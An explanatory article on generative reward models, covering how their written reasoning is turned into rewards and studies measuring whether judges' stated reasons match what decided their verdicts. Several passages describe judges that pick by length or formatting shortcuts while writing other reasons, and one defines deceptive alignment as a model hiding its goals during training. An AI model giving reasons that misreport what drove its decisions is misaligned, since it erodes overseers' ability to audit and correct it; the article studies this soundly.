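# Interpretability of generative reward models: why their written reasoning is hard to audit and control in production

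## Generative reward models and what it means to audit one

A generative reward model is a language model that reads another language model's answer, writes an assessment of it, and ends with a score or a preference. Developers use this result as a reward, the training signal that makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. Because the assessment is ordinary prose, it looks like an explanation of the reward. Researchers disagree about whether it is one, and about how far the people running such a system can check or steer it.

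### Preference pairs, policy and reward

Developers can check a program by running tests, but most of what people ask a chatbot to do, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence, has no such check. For these tasks developers need a substitute for human judgment. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard three-stage method. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses so that it follows instructions. Next, they sample two answers to the same prompt from that model and ask a human annotator which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice form a preference pair, and developers train a reward model on many such pairs to predict which answers annotators would choose. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers receive higher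 rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The annotators are no longer involved by that last stage. The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not a person would have liked it.

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk and wants the reply in one sentence. Answer A is "Boil it for about ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Answer B is "Four minutes gives you a perfectly firm yolk! Older eggs peel more easily, and a pinch of salt in the water helps if the shell cracks." The annotator picks A, noting that four minutes leaves the yolk runny and that B is two sentences long.

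A scalar reward model maps the prompt and one answer directly to a number. Developers usually build it by adding a single linear layer to the fine-tuned language model, on top of the internal representation that the network forms of the text. To train it on choices instead of grades they need a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

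P(chosen preferred) = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_c) + exp(s_r))

Here s_c is the score of the answer the annotator chose and s_r is the score of the rejected answer. If the annotator chose answer A, and the model gives A 2.0 and B 1.0, then exp(2.0) is about 7.39, exp(1.0) is about 2.72, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push harder to raise A's score relative to B's.

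Only the gap between the scores matters in this formula. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. A gap of 1.0 also doesn't show whether A won because of its cooking time, its length or its lack of an exclamation mark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this lack of interpretability first among the scalar model's faults.

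### Input, trace and verdict

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines the type by its output: the reward arrives as text, and developers extract the final score from it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds the order of events, with detailed critiques first and the judgement after them. The input holds the prompt, one or more answers and usually some instructions on how to judge. The trace is the free-form reasoning that the model writes about them. The verdict is the score or preference at the end. For the egg question, trace and verdict might run:

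> The user wants a firm yolk and asked for one sentence. Answer A gives ten minutes, which sets the yolk, and keeps to one sentence. Answer B gives four minutes, which leaves the yolk runny, and adds a sentence of tips. Answer A is better. Verdict: A

The closing letter is the verdict, and everything before it is the trace. In the simplest setup, only the letter is converted to a number and passed to the policy as reward. The trace is available to anyone who wants to know why the model chose that letter.

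People in the field call any language model that does this work a judge, whether it was specially trained or only prompted. Not every judge writes a trace, and the argument about interpretability concerns those that do. Mahan and colleagues describe one variant that reasons before it answers and another that skips the reasoning, where developers read off the probability the model assigns to each possible answer letter. Pan and colleagues make the same distinction between critique-based and probability-based models.

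*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of such judges, formally defines the judge as a model that generates its text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of each token depends on the prompt, both answers and all the tokens so far. The verdict comes near the end of the sequence, so it can depend on the trace. But it can also depend directly on the answers, which are still in the judge's input when it generates the final letter, so the judge can reach a verdict without relying on its written reasons.

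Accuracy was a large part of the appeal from the start. Mahan and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model pick the better of two answers with no training for the task. It agreed with the dataset's labels in 52.25% of cases when it named a winner straight away, little better than chance, and in 67.75% when it reasoned first. They then trained judges on one collection of reasoning problems and tested them on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The best judge that wrote out its reasoning scored 87.2%, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data did worse than chance.

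The method has since been used to train very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a training process without conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that rules and test cases cannot check, a generative reward model scores the answers, and its training data is built around rubrics (explicit lists of criteria). The policy network also serves as this reward model, so it scores its own answers.

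### Whether written reasons make a judge interpretable

Many of the researchers who build or survey these judges say that written reasoning makes them more interpretable. Chen and colleagues call scalar models opaque because no intermediate step justifies the decision, and they present RM-R1 as a gain in both interpretability and accuracy. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that a judge that writes a critique exposes the rationale behind each judgement. *RationalRewards* (2026) makes the same claim for image generation, where structured critiques replace "opaque scalar scoring". The claim has some merit. If a judge writes that ten minutes is too short for a firm yolk, a cook can spot the mistake, whereas a score of 1.0 gives the cook nothing to correct.

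Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Structural Reward Model*, calling generative reward models "uncontrolled" and "black-box". They propose a design in which several separate models each supply a named piece of evidence. Staff at companies that run search engines and recommendation systems must work out why a particular result went wrong, such as whether it was irrelevant, out of date, or from a source with no authority. Liu and colleagues argue that these staff need structured feedback that points to a specific dimension. Traces make this difficult because each is a paragraph in whatever terms the judge used, so even ten thousand of them do not directly give a count of out-of-date results. They also object that generating text one token at a time is inefficient. Their main experiments compare accuracy, however, so the charge of opacity rests on an argument about industrial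 practice, not on a test of what staff could diagnose from either kind of model.

The case in favour has not been tested much more rigorously. RM-R1's headline results are scores on three benchmarks that count correct verdicts. Its reinforcement learning gives a reward of +1 when the final label is right and −1 when it is wrong, with no term for the reasons. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the reasoning of earlier generative models as often superficial. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a broad survey of learning from rewards, rates critiques above scalar scores for interpretability but also lists interpretability among the field's open problems. It concludes that the interpretability of models that disclose their rationales "remains limited" and that their consistency, reliability and faithfulness need more study.

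Much of this disagreement is over the word "interpretable". Pan and colleagues call a judge interpretable if a person can read its reasons, and Liu and colleagues if an operator can find and fix a fault, so both may be right about the same judge. Readability is a weak test, though, as an example from Mahan and colleagues shows. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. A trained judge concedes that the first answer lacks detail but prefers it because the user asked for two. An untrained judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and prefers the second as more comprehensive. Either trace would seem reasonable if read alone, but the two verdicts contradict each other.

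### Four questions for an auditor

It helps to drop the word "interpretable" and ask four separate things about a judge:

1. Is the verdict right?
2. Do the reasons match good reasons?
3. Did the reasons produce the verdict?
4. Can the operator change the criteria and predict what the judge will then do?

An auditor needs only labels to check whether a judge's verdicts are right. The judge's label accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which it picks the same answer as the annotator. Spurious correctness is a correct verdict with reasons that do not match the reference reasons. Given the two egg answers, for example, a judge might correctly pick A but write that A has a calmer tone and that B's exclamation mark is unprofessional, mentioning neither of the annotator's reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which two OpenAI models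 reach the same correct verdict, one with three of the four human reasons and the other with none. Training can widen the gap between label accuracy and the quality of the reasons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a judge was rewarded for its verdicts alone, and its label accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.93% while its score for consistency with human-derived evaluations fell from 30.18 to 27.43. A judge can also give the annotator's reasons and still reach the wrong verdict. It might write that B's eggs will be runny and that B ignores the one-sentence limit, but choose B for its helpful tips.

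A trace's rationale agreement is how closely its reasons match reference reasons written by people or by a stronger model. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that this is an imperfect measure of whether the reasons are good. A trace might include a fair criticism that is missing from the annotator's notes, such as that B's advice on peeling answers a question nobody asked. Another trace might contain the claim that B gets the time wrong because a firm yolk takes twenty minutes. The twenty-minute figure is false, but a lenient comparison would still match this reason to the annotator's complaint about timing.

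A trace is faithful if it reports what actually caused the verdict. Imagine a judge that simply favours the shorter answer. On the egg question it writes the model trace given earlier, word for word, and picks A. Its verdict is correct and both its reasons match the annotator's, but length decided the verdict. Sun and colleagues propose a check on whether the verdict follows from the stated reasons, and this trace could pass that too, because the reasons do support A. To find out, an auditor would have to change the case, for example by cutting answer B to "Four minutes.", which makes it the shorter answer but leaves it just as wrong about the yolk. If the judge then switches to B and praises its brevity, the cooking time did not decide the original verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe this danger in judges trained only on their verdicts, which can pick a winner by length or style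 and then fill in supporting judgements. A faithful trace can still give poor reasons, as it would if this judge wrote "A is shorter, so A wins".

The remaining property to check is control, meaning whether changing the judge's instructions changes its verdicts as intended. Suppose the egg question comes from a cookery site whose owners decide that extra tips are welcome even when a user asks for one sentence, and they add a line saying so to the judge's instructions. A judge with accurate verdicts, good reasons and a faithful trace under the old standard may go on marking answers down for a second sentence, or it may overshoot and start to accept wrong cooking times in any answer with enough tips. The owners need to know beforehand which verdicts will change and which will stay the same, and they can test that only by changing the criteria and comparing verdicts before and after. *R3* (Anugraha,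 Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists controllability separately from interpretability among the things existing reward models lack. The distinction is justified because a judge that wrote no trace could pass this test, provided its verdicts changed in the way the new instructions required.

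## How written reasoning is turned into a reward

Developers have several ways of turning a judge's output into a number, and their choice limits what an auditor can reconstruct afterwards.

### Getting a number out of text

In the simplest method, developers instruct the judge to end with its verdict in a set format, and a program searches for that format and copies whatever it finds there. RM-R1 writes a letter between two answer tags. Other judges grade each answer, often with a whole number from 1 to 10. If a judge gives egg answer A an 8 and answer B a 4, the policy receives only those two numbers. The reasoning about the runny yolk and the one-sentence limit stays in a log file, if a log is kept. Whole-number grades can also hide small differences, because a judge that rates one answer slightly above another may still give both a 7.

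A letter needs more processing, because it records only which of two answers won, and the policy may have written eight. Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, convert letters to scores with a tournament. Their judge compares every answer with every other, which takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. A knockout bracket needs just seven, but it finds only the best answer. A program converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess, and the researchers then trained a policy on those ratings. An answer's Elo rating depends on the strength of its opponents, which is estimated from their other matches, so part of the answer's reward comes from traces that compare only other answers.

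Copying the letter also throws away how close the decision was. The letter probabilities that Mahan and colleagues use preserve that margin, and Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, describe this as a classic way of scoring with a generative judge. One judge may give the letter A a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, and both would print "A". Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round converts such a probability p into a gap between two scores:

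s_A − s_B = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap is 2.20 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. The reward now reflects how confident the model is, but still not its reasons.

That confidence is less informative than it looks if the judge has written a trace first. By the time the verdict is due, the trace has usually arrived at something like "Answer A is better", and the letter A is then close to certain. Most of the real doubt lay earlier, in which trace the judge happened to write. The judge's overall probability of choosing A is an average over every trace t that it could have written, weighted by how likely each one was:

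P(A) = Σ P(t) × P(A given t)

A single run supplies one term of this sum.

There are too many possible traces to list, so developers estimate the sum by running the judge several times with some randomness in its choice of words, then averaging the scores or taking a majority vote. Mahan and colleagues used 32 runs per pair, so the 67.75% accuracy they obtained by letting an untrained model reason first was the accuracy of a vote, not of a single trace. Voting tends to help smaller judges more. Guo and colleagues trained two judges, and 16 votes raised the RewardBench score of the 7-billion-parameter one from 82.2% to 84.8% and that of the 32-billion-parameter one from 91.2% to 91.9%.

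Voting makes a reward harder to audit, however. Suppose a judge writes five traces about the eggs. Two pick A for the cooking time, one picks A because B has an exclamation mark, and two pick B for its helpful tips. If the reward is A's share of the vote, A gets 0.6, but no single trace explains that number because each one supports either a whole win or a whole loss for A. If the reward is decided by simple majority, A gets full marks even though two of the five traces favor B. An auditor who pulls one trace at random gets a useful sample of the judge's reasons, but not an explanation of the reward. Voting also counts the three traces for A together, even though they don't all give the same reason.

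### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and scores

Researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University presented DeepSeek-GRM in April 2025. They designed it to become more accurate as more judgments are sampled. The judge reads a prompt with one or more answers, then writes principles, which are criteria for that particular prompt. For the egg question, these might be a correct cooking time and respect for the length limit. It then critiques each answer against the principles and gives it a score. Because the judge writes new principles on every run, it evaluates the same answers by somewhat different criteria each time.

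Its training has two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, a model writes several judgements of each labelled case. The developers discard every judgement that doesn't give the right answer the highest score, along with the cases that the model got right every time, which are too easy to teach it much. The model then learns to imitate the remaining judgements. In the second stage, the judge is trained with reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer that the label prefers, and −1 if not. It starts rewarding a policy only after this training.

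When using the model, the developers sample many judgements and add up the scores. With 32 samples on a scale of 1 to 10, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, so ties become rare and the reward is finer-grained than any single judgement.

DeepSeek-GRM comes with a meta reward model that filters the sampled judgements before the vote. This scalar model rates each finished judgement, including its principles and critique, and only the top-rated judgements are counted. On a set of knowledge and mathematics questions, Guo and colleagues report a score of 63.6% for DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes and 65.0% when the meta reward model filters them.

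The meta model's training labels come from the same rule as before, which counts a judgement as good if its scores picked the right answer. The meta model reads the trace, so it may provide some quality control on the reasoning, but these labels can teach it to mark down bad reasoning only where bad reasoning tends to go with wrong verdicts.

### RM-R1: borrowed reasoning and self-written rubrics

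Chen and colleagues published RM-R1 a month later. They start with Qwen 2.5, an instruction-following model, and first train it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, a step called distillation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning traces for just under 9,000 preference pairs. About a quarter of the traces reached the wrong answer, mostly on the harder chat questions. For these, they gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty trace and the correct answer, and o3 wrote a new trace that reached the correct answer. They then trained Qwen to reproduce the whole set of traces word by word.

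The repair matters for treating RM-R1's traces as explanations because, in about a quarter of its model examples, the verdict was already known when the reasoning was written. That reasoning can still be sound, but the procedure offers no evidence that the same reasons would have led to the verdict if it had not been known in advance.

RM-R1 is instructed to sort each question into one of two types. If the question calls for reasoning, as in mathematics or programming, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. If the question is conversational, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, justifies the weights, and compares the answers criterion by criterion. When asked to compare two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, it weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%.

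No program uses those percentages in a calculation. The judge writes the weights, then a comparison in prose, then a letter, and the reward depends only on the letter. The judge is then trained with reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs, using the +1 or −1 reward already described. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a reward for correct formatting and saw no significant difference, which they attribute to the distilled model having already learned the format.

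The untouched 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5%. Adding the instruction to write rubrics raised it to 90.1%, then sorting the questions to 90.8%, and then distillation before the reinforcement learning to 91.4%. Most of the gain, 3.7 of 5.6 points, therefore came from rewarding correct verdicts, while the rubrics added 0.6 points.

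### Two variants

Guo and colleagues train their Reward Reasoning Model to judge through reinforcement learning alone, with the same reward for the verdict but without borrowed traces or other examples of good judgements. They start from a Qwen model that had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They do instruct it to consider some general criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness, and not to favour an answer for its length or position.

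In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them properly. Their judge, Branch-and-Rethink, follows a more structured process with two turns. In the first, it picks a few dimensions from a fixed list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible faults in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those possible faults in mind and gives its verdict. On RM-Bench, a test built around subtle errors and misleading style, it picked 2.5 dimensions on average. An operator could at least count how often it picks each dimension across thousands of cases, which is impossible with free-form principles whose wording changes every time.

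The reward for a well-formed trace is 0 if the verdict is right and −10 if it is wrong. A trace that breaks the two-turn format gets −100, which discourages the judge from skipping its reasoning. When Jiao and colleagues removed the format checks, the judge learned to print the answer alone. Rewarding only correct verdicts did not encourage it to write out its reasoning, let alone to make that reasoning true.

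They also tried rewarding the first turn separately. This roughly doubled the compute needed, and the extra signal was too sparse and erratic to train on because they had no reference for a good choice of dimensions. In the final design, both turns receive the reward for the verdict.

### Accuracy in 2025 and since

Jiao and colleagues compared the label accuracy of all four judges on three benchmarks. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 everyday scenarios. The table gives figures as percentages, and its first row shows the strongest scalar model in their comparison.

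| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 86.0 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 75.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |

RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model outperformed DeepSeek-GRM within weeks, and in October 2025 Branch-and-Rethink outperformed all three at less than half the size of the largest. These results are now dated. The general-purpose models they were compared with, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, and in 2026 DeepSeek switched to a policy network that judges its own answers.

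Comparisons between models of different sizes and training data are weak evidence of whether written reasoning helps. Two controlled tests provide better evidence. Guo and colleagues trained a second judge from the same starting model on the same data, but had it give verdicts without written reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the two judges scored nearly the same on RewardBench, 91.2% with reasoning and 90.4% without. The reasoning judge did much better on the benchmark's reasoning problems (98.3% to 90.9%) but worse on its harder chat questions (81.1% to 85.1%). Chen and colleagues ran a similar test and found a larger overall gap, 81.2% with reasoning and 77.4% without, averaged over the three benchmarks. The biggest difference was on RMB's everyday scenarios. Writing out reasons clearly helps a judge with problems that have a checkable solution, but the two tests gave conflicting results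 on the open-ended questions for which developers most need a judge.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

All four judges are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Reinforcement learning algorithms compare each reward with the reward that was expected. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization instead compares the rewards from several attempts at the same case.

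For one preference pair, the judge writes a group of traces, each with its verdict. RM-R1 writes seven. The rule gives each trace i a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts it to an advantage, which measures how far the trace did better or worse than its group:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes every token of a trace more likely if the trace's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two safeguards keep the steps small. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update (20% in RM-R1), and a penalty limits how far the judge drifts from its reference model, as in policy training.

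Suppose that the group has four traces about the eggs, and that a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

- Trace 1 picks A because four minutes leaves the yolk runny.
- Trace 2 picks A because B ignores the one-sentence limit.
- Trace 3 picks A because B's peeling tip is false. (The tip is true. Older eggs do peel more easily.)
- Trace 4 picks B because its tips are helpful.

The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each of the first three traces gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about +0.58. The fourth gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73. RM-R1's rule gives a wrong verdict −1 instead of 0, but the advantages would be the same because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale.

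Trace 3 relies on a false claim about peeling, but it gets the same +0.58 as the two sound traces. The algorithm gives that value to every token in the trace, so the words that make the false claim become more likely along with the letter A. Trace 4 contains a true observation, that B's tips are helpful, but the algorithm pushes it down three times as hard as it pushes the false claim up.

If all four traces had picked A, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Training on this case would not improve the judge, even if three of the traces contained absurd reasons. This happens more often as a judge becomes more accurate, so cases where its verdicts already match the label do nothing to improve its reasons.

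### What a reward for the verdict leaves unchecked

In the RM-R1 paper, Chen and colleagues present the judgement on sickle-cell disease as a model of good practice, with a rubric that rightly puts accuracy first. The judge rejects one of the two lists partly because it includes vision loss, which the trace describes as untypical of the disease. That reason is weak, because sickled blood cells can block vessels in the retina, and doctors screen patients for this. The verdict may well be right on other grounds, and the trace reads better than the one from a judge trained without distillation, which looked mainly at how relevant, complete and tidy the lists were. But a reward based only on the final letter would be the same +1 with or without the remark about vision loss.

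So a verdict-only reward gives good and bad reasons the same score when they lead to the same verdict. Training can still favour good reasons indirectly, because they should lead to correct verdicts more often. Suppose that half of a judge's traces rest on sound reasons and are right 90% of the time, while the other half rest on unsound ones and are right 60% of the time. Over many samples the overall success rate is 75%, as in the egg example. By the same arithmetic, the sound traces get an average advantage of about +0.35 and the unsound ones about −0.35, so training would gradually favour the sound ones. This pressure comes entirely from the gap in accuracy, and would vanish if the unsound traces were also right 90% of the time. With only two answers to choose from, even a coin toss is right half the time, so bad reasons will often be rewarded too.

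Chen and colleagues give a formal argument for why reinforcement learning improves on distillation. In their setting, a judge can rely either on a robust feature, which always agrees with the label, or on a trivial one, such as length, which usually does. Distillation trains the judge on a modest number of successful examples, in which the two features rarely conflict. If they conflict in one example out of 10,000, to take an invented rate, a set of 8,700 has about a 42% chance of containing no conflict, in which case the judge cannot learn to tell the features apart. Reinforcement learning covers far more cases, including failures, so a judge that relies on the trivial feature eventually loses reward. The proof applies to an idealised setting and does not measure what RM-R1 relies on. It also concerns only what drives the verdict, so the written reasoning could cite the robust feature throughout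 even if the trivial one decided the outcome.

The argument has a further limit, because reinforcement learning does not penalize a shortcut that always agrees with the label. Before training, Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a widely used preference collection, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a turn in a conversation, and the chosen answers never did. A judge could have got all of those pairs right by looking for the marker, whatever it wrote about logic and correctness. Chen and colleagues removed those pairs because they had examined the data themselves.

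## Correct verdicts given for the wrong reasons

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can give bad reasons without penalty, but measurements are needed to show how often it does. Two research groups published such measurements in February 2026. Both took preference pairs with a known better answer, had judges explain their choices, and compared the explanations with reference reasons. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, took their references from human annotators. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write or edit the references. In both studies, judges with nearly the same label accuracy differed widely in how well their reasons matched the references.

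Wang and colleagues call a judge that is right for the wrong reasons "deceptively aligned". But in AI safety, that term usually means a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change them, which is the sense Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave it when they introduced it in 2019. Lai and colleagues' term, "spurious correctness", fits the finding better because the Qwen experiments don't test for hidden goals or an intention to deceive.

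### Counting the human reasons a judge finds

The Qwen group's method, MetaJudge, starts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which three experts compare each pair of answers and explain their preferences in free text. GPT-5 splits the explanations into separate points, merges duplicates, and drops vague remarks such as "overall poor". It keeps only complaints, not praise for the better answer. The researchers sampled 250 cases from each of four areas (general conversation, programming, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks), using only cases with three to seven points (4.37 on average). They checked 93 cases by hand and found that the points matched what the experts had written.

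The judge then lists its own reasons, most important first, and gives a verdict. A grading model compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 to 1, in steps of a quarter. A point scores 0 if the judge missed it, contradicted it, or put it so vaguely that a reader could not find the fault. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, which stops a judge from covering everything with one sweeping complaint. All judges must also list the same number of reasons, for example five, so that a long list gives no advantage. The resulting measure is called Rationale Consistency:

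Rationale Consistency = average over all cases of (total match score / number of human points)

This measures recall, so a judge gains credit for finding the human points but loses none for other things it says. A judge that gives five reasons could find all four human points, add a false one, and still score 100%.

In one case, a user asks for "powerful ads" for a game called Tips that people play in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts prefer answer B, noting that answer A never names the game, uses hashtags, and runs past 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both choose B. o3 scores 75% because its reasons include three of the experts' four points. It cites the missing name, B's missing idea, and the length of A's ads, correctly putting at least two of them at 110 to 120 characters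 (they have 119 and 120). o3-mini includes none of the four points and scores 0%. It credits B for its emoji, its clear labels, and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and faults A for not mentioning a character count. It took the heading as evidence that B had kept to the limit, so it might have given the same credit to an answer with that heading and ads of 150 characters.

Across all 19 models, label accuracy ranged from roughly 76% to 82%, and Rationale Consistency from about 0.2 to 0.4. More accurate models generally identified more of the points humans had raised, with some large exceptions. At similar accuracy, o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash also scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so their ranking now matters less than the spread in their scores.

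Even the best models found only about 40% of the experts' complaints. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet replace people as a source of reasons. They may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how a person would score. Each list combines the comments of three experts, and a single expert would rarely make all the points. In another of their cases, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The losing answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized", and then explains metaphors. The combined list has three points: the "mesmerized" remark has no source, the answer never refutes the claim about hypnosis, and the part on metaphor is irrelevant. One of the three experts made only the first point, so she would score 33% against the combined list.

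The same case shows that a sound reason can receive no credit. GPT-5, tested as a judge, found all three points and also criticised the answer for mentioning Howe instead of Douglas Hurd, who was one of Thatcher's ministers. One expert had also mentioned Hurd's real first name, but the step that splits up the explanations discarded the remark as extraneous. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't distinguish bad reasons from good ones that are missing from the list.

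The measure is at least repeatable. When Wang and colleagues replaced the grading model with DeepSeek-R1, the scores barely changed (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). They also built a second test from 207 pairs of creative writing, with different annotators, and the models ranked in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85). The wide gaps between models are therefore probably real, even though the absolute scores depend on how the lists were made.

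### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

Lai and colleagues grade each trace as pass or fail. Their grader identifies the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error, and checks whether the judge's trace explicitly mentions them. In a hypothetical example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and gives some advice in bullet points, and the other gives a short lecture on the amygdala. If the judge prefers the sympathetic answer for its bullet points, its trace would fail, because the decisive factor in the reference is empathy.

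Two measures follow from this test. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose traces fail. The fidelity score is the share of all cases in which the verdict is correct and the trace passes, so the two are linked:

fidelity score = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

The 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model (RRM-32B) has a label accuracy of 74.7% on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts are spurious. Its fidelity score is therefore 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%. Out of 1,000 cases, it would get 253 verdicts wrong, 441 right with reasons that fail the test, and 306 right with reasons that pass.

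The table gives percentages on HelpSteer3 for some of the judges tested. Its last three rows show one Qwen model before training and after two kinds of training.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
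| RM-R1, 32B, from Qwen | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

All nine accuracies lie within six points, but the fidelity scores span 43 points. An operator comparing only accuracy would have little reason to prefer RM-R1 to RRM-32B, although RM-R1's correct verdicts are spurious much less often. Part of that difference may be because RM-R1 learned from reasoning traces by Claude and o3, while RRM-32B was trained without example judgements. But the two judges also differ in other ways, and the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

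Lai and colleagues also report lower spurious correctness in models that reason at length before answering. This held for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking version had a higher rate than its chat version on all three benchmarks (29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3).

Gemini 3 Pro's top ranking is suspect because it also supplied the references and graded the matches. On HelpSteer3, it merged the three experts' comments into one explanation, with instructions to treat their findings as fact. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have labels but no explanations, so Gemini 3 Pro was told which answer had won and asked to justify the result. On these two benchmarks, its spurious correctness was below 2%, even though its label accuracy on PPE-Preference was only 62.7%, lower than RRM-32B's. Its low spurious correctness there is mostly a measure of self-consistency,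 because when it got a verdict right, its reasons nearly always agreed with reasons it had written earlier.

To check the grading, people repeated it on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had reached the right verdict, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports using Gemini to compare another model's trace with a reference, but it doesn't show that the references are good or that Gemini is impartial towards its own traces. The HelpSteer3 figures are the most trustworthy of the three sets because the references are based on people's comments. Comparisons among the other judges are more reliable than comparisons with Gemini.

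A verdict can have several sound reasons, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a strict test could fail a valid alternative. They consider this more of a theoretical worry than a practical one, arguing that the strongest models rarely fail, so the reasons must be fairly objective on good data. This argument is only partly convincing. Strong language models may agree with Gemini because they resemble it, and the strongest models in the Qwen study missed more than half of the points on the human lists. The two results can both be true, since the yes-or-no test requires only the decisive factors, which is easier than finding every complaint.

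### What a reward for verdicts does to the reasons

The arithmetic in the last section suggested that rewarding only the verdict would strengthen good and bad reasons alike whenever they led to the right answer. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with such a reward, giving 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Its label accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The fidelity score, which measures how often the judge is right for matching reasons, therefore fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

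A verdict-only reward doesn't always damage the reasons. After the same training, the spurious correctness of their smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%. On RewardBench 2 it rose by about a point, but label accuracy rose so much, from 82.7% to 89.2%, that the fidelity score improved as well.

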